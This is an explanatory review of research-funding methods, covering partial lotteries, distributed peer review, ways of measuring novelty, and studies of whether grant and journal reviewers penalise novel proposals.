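# Do lotteries and distributed peer review favour novel research? Evidence from science funding and its use for AI alignment funders

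## How do funders choose research, and what would it mean to favour novelty?

A research grant is money that a government agency or charitable foundation gives scientists for a project they have proposed. Funders rarely have enough money for every good project, so they have to choose, mostly by peer review, in which other scientists read the proposals and advise on which ones deserve support. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that over 95% of UK medical research funding is awarded this way.

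Critics have long complained that peer review favours safe, familiar projects over unusual ones. Funders have tried two of the proposed remedies. In a partial lottery, the funder draws lots among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough. In distributed peer review, applicants to a call score one another's proposals. Both are also promoted for other reasons, such as saving time, and it isn't obvious that either helps novel research.

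### An ordinary grant round

A funding round begins with a call, in which the funder announces who may apply, for what kind of work, and by when. Staff then discard ineligible applications. UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), a study of selection methods for UK Research and Innovation, a large British public funder, describes the steps that typically follow, known as panel review. Two or three outside experts read each proposal remotely, a panel ranks the proposals from best to worst, and the funder's leadership signs off the result.

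According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, the outside experts judge each application on its own, against published criteria. Where possible, the applicant gets a chance to answer their comments. The panel then compares the applications with each other.

In the Swiss National Science Foundation's fellowships for junior researchers, for example, two referees score each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), and the foundation uses the scores to sort proposals into three groups: fund, discuss and reject. In February 2020 the humanities panel had 14 members and 23 submissions. It discussed 11 of them, with money left for four. The panel ranked those 11 by its own scores, and the funding line, the rank or score above which proposals receive money, fell below the fourth.

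The budget determines where that line falls, so the proposal in fifth place may have nothing wrong with it. It may not even be worse than the fourth, because scores near the line are often almost identical and each average rests on a limited number of opinions. Heyard and colleagues point to a calculation that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers per proposal to detect the smaller differences reliably, and no funder is going to recruit that many.

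### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't distinguish between good proposals, funders can stop asking them to. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that reviewers should only identify the most meritorious proposals and that a draw should pick the winners. The fundable pool is the set of proposals that pass the quality threshold and enter the draw.

Funders have since built quite different things under the name of "lottery". Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, classify them by how much they leave to chance. Suppose a call attracts 100 applications, the budget covers 20 grants, and reviewers consider 50 of the applications good enough to fund. The main variants could then run like this:

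| Variant | What reviewers settle | What the draw settles |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-break lottery | 18 grants, and that five proposals tie for the last two | Which two of the five win |
| Lottery with bypass | The 10 best proposals, funded outright | Which 10 of the other 40 fundable proposals win |
| Lottery of the whole fundable pool | Which 50 proposals enter | Which 20 of the 50 win |
| Lottery-first selection | Which 20 of the 40 drawn applications win | Which 40 of the 100 applications go on to peer review |

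The Swiss foundation uses a tie-break lottery, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund have used the bypass variant, and the Health Research Council of New Zealand draws from the whole fundable pool. Feliciani and colleagues knew of no funder that had run a full lottery, which uses no reviewers.

These labels hide a good deal of discretion. In a lottery with bypass, the draw might settle 10% of the grants or 90%, and a 90% draw has far more in common with a whole-pool lottery than with a 10% one. Tie-breaks have a similar dial, because somebody has to decide what counts as a tie. Heyard and colleagues propose a statistical answer. They estimate each proposal's underlying quality from its scores, after allowing for the fact that some assessors are stricter than others, and then compute an expected rank:

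expected rank of proposal *i* = 1 + the sum, over every rival *k*, of the probability that *k* is at least as good as *i*

If a proposal has two rivals and each has an even chance of being better, its expected rank is 2. The method then puts a 50% credible interval around each rank, a range that has a one-in-two chance of containing the true rank. Proposals whose interval overlaps the funding line enter the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level a political choice, meant to keep the groups in the draw small. A 95% interval would put more proposals into the draw on the same scores.

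*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that drawing from the whole pool can fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better. The bypass exists largely to prevent this.

Lottery-first selection reverses the usual order by holding the draw before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes a German scheme in which applicants submit an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and only those who win the draw write a full proposal for peer review. The other variants save panels some debate but still require every applicant to write a full application.

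*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) notes that numerous agencies have justified their lotteries on the grounds that they save reviewers time. Proponents also hope for less arbitrary decisions near the funding cutoff, less partiality, and more high-risk research. A lottery could therefore achieve everything its funder wanted without funding any additional novel projects.

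### Letting applicants review each other

Distributed peer review comes from astronomy, where observatories must ration telescope time. Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari outlined it in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009). After the deadline, the observatory sends each applicant a handful of rival proposals from the same subfield. Applicants rank these, and the observatory combines the rankings. More applications still mean more reviewing, but the applicants do that work themselves. The European Southern Observatory later adopted a version, and several grant funders have followed.

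UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026) sets out the rules for a recent call of this kind. Each team reviews six to ten other applications within four weeks and scores them from 1 to 6. A team that misses the deadline without a good excuse loses its own application.

The obvious worry is that applicants will mark down their competitors. UKRI's main defence is to split the applications into two pools and rank each separately. Applicants in one pool review only applications in the other, so a harsh score can't improve their own ranking. UKRI also avoids having two teams review each other, and moderators can recommend discarding reviews that give low scores without justification.

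Each team reviews about eight applications, so each application should receive about eight reviews, compared with two or three outside reviews in an ordinary round. Distributed review changes who the reviewers are and how many there are, but UKRI still ranks proposals by average score, so one that half its reviewers love and half dislike can still lose to one that everybody finds quite good.

### What counts as novel

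Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, define novelty as the extent to which a contribution differs from existing knowledge. How novel a contribution looks therefore depends on what it is compared with. A statistical technique that economists have used for decades may be quite new in ecology, so it would look much more novel compared with ecology papers than with all of science.

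Novelty and risk are different, though people often use "novel" and "risky" as if they meant the same thing. UKRI's 2023 review treats "high-risk", "frontier", "transformative" and "breakthrough" research as names for a single aim. An attempt to repeat a known measurement at a hundred times the precision may well fail, even though it contains no new idea. A test that combines two reliable techniques for the first time is novel but nearly certain to produce an answer. Risk concerns how a project might turn out. Across a set of grants, it appears as outcome dispersion, meaning how widely the results spread, from failures to large successes.

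Quality is also separate from novelty. It includes the soundness of the plan, the importance of the question and the competence of the team. Many ideas are untried because they are bad, so lower average scores for novel proposals don't by themselves show that reviewers are biased. Reviewers are accused of imposing a novelty penalty, which is a lower score or chance of funding for a more novel proposal or applicant when other measured traits are equal. Such a gap could still reflect differences in quality, since nobody can observe a proposal's true quality directly.

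Interdisciplinary work draws on several fields, but it isn't necessarily novel. Statisticians and doctors routinely run clinical trials together, for example. Novel work can stay within one field, as when a mathematician has a startling idea in number theory. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) also distinguishes a proposal's novelty relative to the whole literature from its distance from a particular reviewer's expertise. A reviewer may not understand a project that specialists would consider routine.

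### Putting a number on it

To study this at scale, researchers need a novelty indicator, a number that stands in for novelty. The many existing indicators give conflicting results.

Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty using keywords. They hired a librarian to tag grant proposals with Medical Subject Headings, the roughly 26,600 terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. For each proposal, they calculated what fraction of all possible pairs of its terms had never occurred together in PubMed, the library's database of life-science papers. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if six of them are new, the score is 9%. They then converted these fractions to percentiles. This measure misses concepts too new to have a heading, and a new way of using two familiar things together scores nothing if an earlier paper mentioned both. It also counts pairs as novel when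 they are unseen because combining them is pointless.

Novelty can also be measured from a paper's reference list. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, treat each journal as a body of knowledge and look for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Their example is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on imaging brain tissue with an electron microscope. It cites 19 journals, which makes 171 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, and each joined *Nature Materials* to a journal in a field such as neuroscience or cell biology. Wang and colleagues weight each new pair by its difficulty, defined as 1 minus the similarity of the two journals' citation patterns. All nine scored close to 1, for a total of 8.99, which places the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

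Journals are a crude proxy for ideas, though. Some, such as *Nature* and *Science*, publish work from many fields, and authors can cite an unusual journal in passing. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) found that an older measure based on journal pairs matched experts' novelty tags less well than a measure based on the papers' text.

*Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2025) measures text distance by using a language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A paper's distance is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar paper from the previous five years, so a similarity of 0.70 gives a distance of 0.30. Because the measure depends on wording, it can give a high score to an unoriginal paper on an obscure topic and a low score to a new idea described in the field's standard phrases. *Beyond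 Citations* also counts word pairs that appear for the first time, such as "dna" with "microarray".

Some of these measures rely on hindsight. Wang and colleagues count a new journal pair only if another paper reuses it within three years, and Arts and colleagues drop word pairs that never recur. Both filters reasonably remove flukes, but they also remove novel ideas that nobody built on, and funders of exploratory research should expect many of those. Funders also can't apply these filters to new proposals, because the filters depend on later papers.

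Hindsight is the whole basis of the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) gives the usual formula:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. With 60, 20 and 20 such papers, D is 0.4, because most of them cite the paper without citing the work it built on. If later papers nearly always cite it alongside that older work, D is negative. D therefore measures how later researchers used a paper. Arts and colleagues point out that D can't capture novelty at the time of publication, *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) classifies it as a measure of impact, and *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found almost no correlation between D and the study's own standardised novelty scores. An increase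 in disruptive papers after a change in funding is of interest, but it doesn't show that reviewers chose more novel proposals.

The field hasn't settled on a best indicator of novelty. A prize competition to build better indicators opened in September 2025 and attracted 30 teams (Anajama 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*). RAND's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* says the indicators are compared with expert novelty scores for close to 38,000 publications. A reviewer can recognise a proposal as highly novel and still give it a low mark, so relying on experts' novelty scores is not necessarily circular, even though the complaint is about how experts treat novelty.

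Almost all of these indicators were designed for published papers. Funders treat applications as confidential, so researchers who can't see the proposals may score the applicants' earlier papers instead. This is a weak substitute, because early-career applicants have few papers to score, and those papers reflect what past funders, co-authors and journals were willing to support. The bigger problem is that earlier papers describe the applicant's past work, not the proposal. A scientist with 20 conventional papers may be proposing a complete departure from them. If a new procedure persuades the same people to send in bolder ideas, an indicator based on their old papers won't change.

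### Where a procedure could make a difference

A funding procedure can favour novelty when people decide whether to apply and what to propose, when the funder chooses among the applications, and when the winners do their research.

Suppose a call receives 100 applications, 10 of them highly novel, and a panel funds 20 projects, including only one of the novel ones. Drawing 20 at random from all 100 would fund two novel projects on average, because it would remove the panel's preference against novelty without adding a preference for it. If news of the draw also encouraged bolder applications, so that 20 of the 100 were highly novel, the same draw would fund four on average. Half of the novel grants would then result from a change in who applied or what they wrote, which a study comparing winners with losers within that round would not detect.

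A lottery's effect on which proposals are funded can also differ from its effect on which are submitted. A tie-break lottery affects only a few decisions, but it might still change what people submit if they believe their odds have improved. A draw at the end of the process can't help an idea that nobody submitted. Luebber and colleagues likewise point out that a late draw may remove bias from the final decision but can't undo bias in who applied.

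What happens after the award is the hardest part to trace, because scientists don't always do what they proposed. Someone who wins a small grant for a strange idea but will need an ordinary panel's approval for the next grant has good reason to return to safer work within a year or two. A long grant with few conditions might instead let a cautious applicant become more adventurous. To measure these effects, researchers have to follow grantees for years and compare them with similar people who didn't get the money.

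## Do expert reviewers mark down novel proposals?

In most of the grant competitions studied, the most novel proposals or applicants did worse than comparable conventional ones. Estimates of the gap vary widely, from more than a quarter of the scoring scale in one experiment to at most two percentage points in the chance of funding in a study of a Danish foundation. At the US National Institutes of Health, however, novelty was associated with better odds of renewal, and scientific journals seem to prefer novel papers.

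### An experiment with 150 proposals

Boudreau and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School to run a grant competition on diseases of the hormone system. The school asked for short proposals, each written by one person and setting out a research idea. The 12 best would receive $2,500 each and a better chance at a share of $1 million in seed grants later. The school received 150 proposals, which averaged about six pages.

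The reviewers were 142 members of the medical faculty with an average of 101 publications each. About a third had published on the disease area, a third had only co-authored papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, which produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. In an ordinary round, staff pick reviewers who seem suited to each proposal, so an unusual proposal may get an unusual set of reviewers. Random assignment prevents this. The process was also triple-blind. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it, and applicants didn't know who the reviewers were, so applicants' reputations and panel dynamics couldn't affect the scores.

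Each reviewer rated a proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10. Boudreau and colleagues then compared these scores with the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that were new. With other measured traits equal, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, with a standard error of 0.64. This is a large gap, slightly more than the scores' standard deviation of 2.6.

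Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, and the overall penalty came largely from the most novel fifth. Reviewers apparently like moderate novelty. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues found something similar inside a professional services firm, where research projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the money they asked for.

Policy documents often leave out this detail. The Research Council of Norway's *Stepping up funding of high-risk/high-gain research* (2022), a brief by its international advisory board, quotes Boudreau and colleagues as finding that reviewers "uniformly and systematically" mark proposals down as novelty increases. That wording comes from a 2012 draft, and the published results don't support "uniformly".

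The size of the penalty is also open to doubt. Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal but not how novel it was, so they had to adjust for differences between proposals in topic, length, number of references and figures, and the applicant's publications and citations. They had all these details only for applicants from inside the university, so the estimate rests on 689 of the 2,130 scores. Extra scores of the same proposal also add no variation in novelty. At 14 scores per proposal, the 689 scores correspond to about 49 proposals, and the most novel fifth might be only ten or so.

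Nearly all of the estimated penalty also depends on the adjustments. Across the full 2,130 scores, the raw correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, which amounts to a gap of about 0.3 points between the least and most novel proposals, around a tenth of the headline figure. Boudreau and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the adjustments. Adding more information about the applicants left the penalty intact, at 3.10 points, and the adjustments explained almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate term for every proposal would have. They conclude that little is left for a hidden factor to explain. But the adjustments include separate terms for individual keywords, and with so few proposals, a long list of keywords could account for a lot of variation by chance.

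The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a register of innovation trials, gives a less dramatic summary of an earlier version of the analysis, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Among 150 proposals, that is a drop of about seven places, so the proposal in eighth place would still have lost its prize.

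The experiment gives much firmer evidence about the effect of expertise, because it randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Reviewers who had never published on the disease area scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On a finer measure, which compares a reviewer's own publications with the proposal's keywords, the most distant reviewers scored about a point higher than the closest. Ranking the proposals by only their closest experts' scores moved each one by 32 places on average. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more flaws.

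Outsiders were more generous to proposals in general, but Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that they were especially generous to novel ones. The estimated interaction between distance and novelty was −0.38, with a standard error of 1.06, which is too imprecise to rule out a difference of a point or more in either direction. It is therefore unclear whether sending novel proposals to outsiders would reduce any penalty for novelty.

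### Novel track records at two European funders

Scientists may behave differently when careers are at stake than they do in a university contest for $2,500 prizes, so the European Research Council (ERC) is a better test. The European Union set it up in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" basic research, with grants that average about €2 million over five years. The ERC explicitly told its panels not to avoid risk, so it should be less likely than other large public funders to penalise novel proposals.

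Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, studied applicants from the ERC's first seven years and scored each applicant's earlier papers with Wang and colleagues' measure of new journal pairs. Their working paper, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), reports that the ERC received about 43,000 applications between 2007 and 2013 and funded about 4,400.

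Applicants with a history of highly novel research were less likely to win than those without one. This was also true among applicants who had written some of the most cited papers in their fields, so weaker records don't fully explain the gap. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, but those at top institutions didn't face it. Panels may be more willing to fund an unusual scientist if a famous university has already hired them.

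Veugelers and colleagues also compared how the novelty of winners' and losers' work changed from before the application to after it. Among established scientists, winners' work didn't become more novel relative to losers' work. Early-career winners' work did become more novel relative to that of applicants who failed at the second stage, but partly because the losers cut back on highly novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret the cutback as a lesson learned, since many of the losers would be preparing to apply again.

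If they are right, a novelty penalty does more damage than the rejections alone, because it also discourages future novel proposals. But regression to the mean could also explain the fall in novelty. Highly novel papers are rare, so a scientist who has just published one will often not publish another in the next few years. If panels reject such scientists more often, the rejected group will contain more of them, and its novelty will tend to fall even if nobody changes strategy. Comparing changes between the two groups doesn't by itself remove this effect.

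ERC grants also may not make researchers bolder. Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz compared grantees with equally excellent unfunded applicants in a conference poster, *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?* They found that the funding didn't increase novelty, and that grantees relied more on established knowledge than on unconventional ideas.

The ERC has since dropped its old motto, "high-risk, high-gain". Research Professional News' *What's going on in Europe* (2024) reports that its president, Maria Leptin, said people found the phrase confusing. It was meant to stop panels from being conservative, and Leptin said the ERC was not backing away from projects with unpredictable results. The ERC now calls for "ambitious" research instead, according to EU-Büro's *ERC President's report on changes in research assessment*.

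Leptin's explanation predates the 2025 article but suggests a rebuttal to it. The European Research Council's *Evaluation of research proposals* (2024) says that the ERC no longer prescribes a profile for applicants and that its evaluations focus primarily on the proposed project. The article studied track records from 2007 to 2013, so it can't show how panels behave under the new rules. The ERC can't easily dismiss the study as the work of hostile outsiders, though, because Veugelers sat on its governing council from 2013 to 2018 and the ERC supplied the data.

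*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) is a smaller but more detailed study of Sinergia, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme for teams attempting breakthrough research. It covers all 255 applications from 2008 to 2012, of which the foundation funded 114. A scientist counted as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that had never been cited together before, and at least 20 later papers had cited the same pair.

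Novel scientists made up 17% of applicants but only 5% of the roughly 15,000 other active scientists at Swiss universities. Much of that difference arose because applicants were more senior and had published about four times as many papers, which gave them more chances to qualify as novel. After adjusting for such factors, Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that a novel scientist was about 15% more likely to apply than an otherwise similar one. Evidently, a reputation for conservative panels wasn't keeping novel scientists away.

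Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower than others on a six-point scale, and their estimated chance of funding was 31 percentage points lower, in a programme that funded 45% of applications. However, the sample is small, and the estimate for the score only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published shares imply that only about 35 applications had a novel leader and that about ten of those were funded. That is a success rate of roughly 29%, compared with 47% for the rest, so the raw gap is about 18 points.

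Ayoubi and colleagues also looked at whole teams. Teams with a few novel members received no detectable penalty, but teams in which more than two thirds of the members were novel were clearly marked down. This resembles the Harvard pattern, in which reviewers tolerated novelty up to a point. The average share of novel scientists was also highest at the two ends of the grading scale, at 24% among applications with the worst grade and 22% among those with the best, compared with 11% to 13% in the middle grades. Perhaps the Swiss panel tended to judge novel teams as either very good or very poor, but the evidence for this is weak because only 22 applications received the top grade.

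The ERC and Sinergia studies both measure the novelty of people's past papers, so neither shows that panels marked down novel proposals. The Sinergia panel also graded applicants' profiles together with their plans, so the results would look the same whether it disliked unconventional CVs or unconventional ideas. A funder would need to fix these two problems differently.

### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

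Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, review the grant studies and conclude that research with the features of breakthroughs is consistently at a disadvantage, but the results of the studies they list are less uniform than that.

The best recent evidence on actual proposals comes from *Selecting for novelty*, a 2026 working paper by Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni, which analysed ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. According to Franzoni and Veugelers' description of the paper, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, and a penalty appeared only after the panels had met. Among proposals in the same call with the same budget and average score, novel ones were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded. The average success rate was 21.4%, so the foundation would fund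 19 or 20 out of 100 novel proposals where it might otherwise have funded 21. A funder might reasonably want to correct this, but the problem is far smaller than the Harvard figures suggest.

The French evidence is ambiguous. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a doctoral thesis by Lanoë (2019) on French national research agency programmes that aimed to open up new areas. They report in their text that scientists with a history of novel work were more likely to apply but not more likely to win, but in their summary table they list the same scientists as less likely to win. If the text is correct, panels ignored novelty even in programmes meant to encourage it, which is disappointing but isn't a penalty.

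At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, the answer depends on what one measures. Franzoni and Veugelers cite Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), who showed that the NIH favoured research building on ideas seven to ten years old over research building on newer or older ones. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) separated risk from novelty using a much larger dataset of 103,164 R01 awards made between 1980 and 2015. The R01 is the standard NIH grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory. They couldn't see rejected first applications, so they studied which existing grants were renewed.

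They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that each grant had produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

| Sign of risk taking | What Azoulay and Greenblatt measured | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and flops | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | −9.5 points |
| Disruption | Highest score on the disruption index among its papers | −11.1 points |
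| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the scientist | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no comparable grantee was using | −4.0 points |

Risky grants did worse on all four measures, but novel grants were more likely to be renewed. Franzoni and Veugelers count this study as evidence of a penalty and don't mention the result for novelty.

Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly simple to test. Barry Marshall, one of the discoverers, drank the bacteria and developed gastritis. Reviewers who care mainly about whether a project will work could accept a novel idea like this and still reject a less original project with a doubtful method.

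The NIH result doesn't rule out a novelty penalty for first-time applications, because every grant in the data had already been funded once. If the original panels had demanded more from novel proposals, the novel ones they funded would have been unusually good and likely to do well at renewal. The risk measures are also flawed, because they count a grant with one famous paper and one uncited paper as risky, when the reviewers may just have disliked the uncited paper.

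### Why journals look different

Many scientists believe that expert reviewers for journals also prefer safe work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested this with confidential records from 49 journals. The data covered 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 journals in the physical sciences. Unlike most studies of publishing, this one included rejected manuscripts.

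Each manuscript's scores for novelty and conventionality depended on how unusual the pairs of journals in its reference list were. Novelty was based on the most unusual pairs and conventionality on the typical pair, so a manuscript could score highly on both if most of its pairs were common and a few were very unusual.

The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 5.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6). Conventionality helped far more, by 19.9 points, although less conventional papers did better at *Cell*. At most of these journals, then, the best strategy was to do something new that readers could easily connect with what they already knew.

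Editors seem to account for much of the preference for novelty. They sent the most novel manuscripts out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel. Outside reviewers' recommendations, pooled across journals, hardly varied with novelty. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic about two manuscripts, editors tended to choose the more novel one. The preference also varied by journal. An earlier version of the study, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing? Evidence from Journal Peer Review*, covered two biology journals and found a premium of 18.5 points for novelty at the leading one but no clear preference at the middle-tier one.

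The most important difference between a journal article and a grant proposal is probably that the article reports finished work. Authors can answer a sceptical reviewer with results, whereas applicants have to ask the reviewer to imagine them. Teplitskiy and colleagues add that funders rely more heavily on applicants' track records. Many weak or unlucky novel projects never become manuscripts, so journals receive a better selection of novel work than funders do. In the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy says that novel ideas may still face a disadvantage at earlier stages.

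Liang, Mao and Li analysed about 700,000 publications and found that journals took longer to process papers that were more novel (summarised in Information Matters' *Higher novelty, longer handling process*, 2022). A delay is much less serious than a rejection, and reviewers may well need more time to check an unfamiliar argument. But a long delay could harm a young scientist whose contract is about to end.

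The journal study is good evidence against the idea that expert reviewers are hostile to novelty in every setting. It provides little evidence about how they treat a novel plan that nobody has tried yet.

### Bias, or an accurate forecast?

Even a real penalty might be an accurate forecast, if novel projects do worse on average.

Suppose a conventional proposal will almost certainly produce something worth 5 units, while a novel one has a 10% chance of producing something worth 40 and will otherwise produce nothing. The novel proposal is worth 4 on average, so an unbiased reviewer who rates proposals by their average value should rank it second. Rating it at 2 would be a mistake. A funder with many grants to give might still want the novel project because it is hoping for a few results worth 40. In that case, the reviewer's forecast of 4 is correct, and the funder's error was to rank proposals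 by their average value.

Boudreau and colleagues lean towards the view that reviewers misjudge novel ideas because they apply an established way of thinking to ideas outside it. They admit that they can't rule out that novel projects inherently produce worse results on average. One of their arguments against this is that novel projects should have more variable outcomes, so accurate scores for them should also vary more, but the actual scores didn't. This isn't very convincing, because reviewers can agree on a project's expected value even when its outcome is very uncertain, just as people can agree on what a lottery ticket is worth.

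The evidence on how novel research turns out is mixed. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the papers Wang and colleagues classed as novel received more citations on average, and were more likely to become hits but also more likely to be ignored. If novel proposals had similar results, reviewers who marked them down would be making a mistake. But the sample included only published papers, so it left out projects that failed before publication. A paper also counted as novel only if later papers reused its new journal pair, so the definition of novelty already required some success.

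Other work in the same review, however, gives reviewers what may be good reason to be wary of applicants with bold plans in fields new to them. Foster and colleagues (2015) found that papers on previously unexplored chemical relationships were more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail, and that on balance scientists could expect higher returns from safer work. Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further scientists move from their previous work.

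Another approach is to check whether funded novel proposals perform better than funded conventional ones, as they should if reviewers hold novel proposals to a higher standard. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study by Banal-Estañol and colleagues (2019) of applications to Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win grants, but those that won tended to be more successful. This is what we would expect if reviewers held those teams to a higher standard, though interdisciplinary work needn't be novel.

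Azoulay and Greenblatt apply similar reasoning to risk. Among renewed NIH grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, so the panels may have been turning away valuable work. They also argue that a penalty makes the least sense when reviewers know least about a project's likely value, because scientists would then learn the most from trying it. If so, panels should be most lenient with new investigators and in novel areas. But the penalty on risk was harsher for new investigators. It also seemed harsher in novel areas, although in their revised abstract they say only that it "tends to be".

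Comparing the average winners can mislead, because a test for bias should look at proposals near the funding line, and the average winner may be well above it. If novel proposals vary more in quality and every proposal faces the same standard, the best novel ones could pull up their group's average and make it look as though the panel had been too hard on them. Novel papers also tend to take longer to become highly cited, so a funder that checked its grants after three years might wrongly conclude that its cautious reviewers had been right.

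Writing for Brookings in 2023, Azoulay proposed that the NIH open its records of unsuccessful applications to researchers, who could then check whether risky proposals are penalised at the first application. He also proposed that the NIH run randomised trials of changes to peer review. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that the NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality and keeps only the averages, so some of the evidence no longer exists.

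Even complete records wouldn't show what the rejected projects would have achieved. To find out, a funder would have to support some proposals regardless of score, ideally chosen at random from a wide range of scores. Researchers could then compare novel and conventional projects that had received the same score. If the novel ones did better on average, reviewers had underrated them. If the two groups did equally well, the scores were fair forecasts, and low marks for novel proposals weren't evidence of bias.

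Such a trial would have to be large, because much of the value of novel research may come from rare successes. If one novel project in 20 produced a major result, a funder that supported 100 would expect five but could easily get two or eight by chance. It would need many hundreds of grants, and probably a decade or more, to learn whether its reviewers had been too harsh.

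## What in the review process produces the penalty, and can scoring rules remove it?

Studies differ on where in the review process novel proposals are penalised. In the Harvard experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers who worked alone already gave novel proposals lower scores, but at the Novo Nordisk Foundation the penalty appeared only after the panels had met. Abolishing panel meetings might therefore remove the penalty at Novo Nordisk but not the one at Harvard.

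Critics suggest that the penalty may arise because reviewers misjudge ideas outside their experience or count faults more heavily than merits. They also suggest that panels, because they need to agree, may reject any proposal that one member dislikes.

### Possible causes

Misjudgment is hard to demonstrate because nobody knows the true value of an untried idea. The Harvard experiment gives this explanation little support, since outsiders gave higher scores than specialists overall, but the gap was not detectably larger for novel proposals.

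There is better evidence that reviewers give faults more weight than merits. In *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave experienced reviewers mock comments on proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses that the comments described. Risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than strengths did. An untried method gives reviewers more to worry about, so this habit could hurt novel proposals even if nobody objects to novelty itself. But the experiment did not vary novelty, and the reviewers were reacting to someone else's comments.

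The case against consensus comes largely from funders. According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, too risky or even naive. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues (2015) in which discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a funding line, more often down than up. This finding shows that meetings can change which applications are funded, but not whether they affect novel proposals more than others.

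### When reviewers see lower scores

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments in grant competitions at an American medical school. Across both competitions, 369 reviewers assessed 97 projects, producing 761 reviewer-project pairs. The first competition gave prizes of $500 or $1,000 for short proposals on using computation to solve health problems. The second gave grants of up to $50,000 for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body.

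Each reviewer scored a proposal alone and then saw a range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers. Lane and colleagues had invented these scores, so they carried no information about the proposal. The reviewer could then revise the original score. The scale ran from 1 to 8 in the first competition and from 1 to 9 in the second.

Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Both figures are relative to reviewers whose own score fell inside the range they saw. In a small control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed a score.

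The design may explain part of this asymmetry. Reviewers who had given a very high score could see lower scores but not higher ones, and they had more room to move down. Lane and colleagues looked separately at 430 pairs with scores in the middle of the scale, where reviewers could see either higher or lower scores. In this group the average cut was 0.63 points and the average increase was 0.56, nearly the same. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when they compared each reviewer's reactions across several proposals, but those estimates have standard errors of about 0.16.

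The reviewers' comments fit the idea that criticism prompts reviewers to look for faults. In the second experiment, 85% of comments written after reviewers saw lower scores dealt with the evaluation criteria, such as the study's design or likely impact, compared with 74% after they saw higher scores. Reviewers who saw scores near their own were more likely to write that they were confident in their judgment or agreed with the others.

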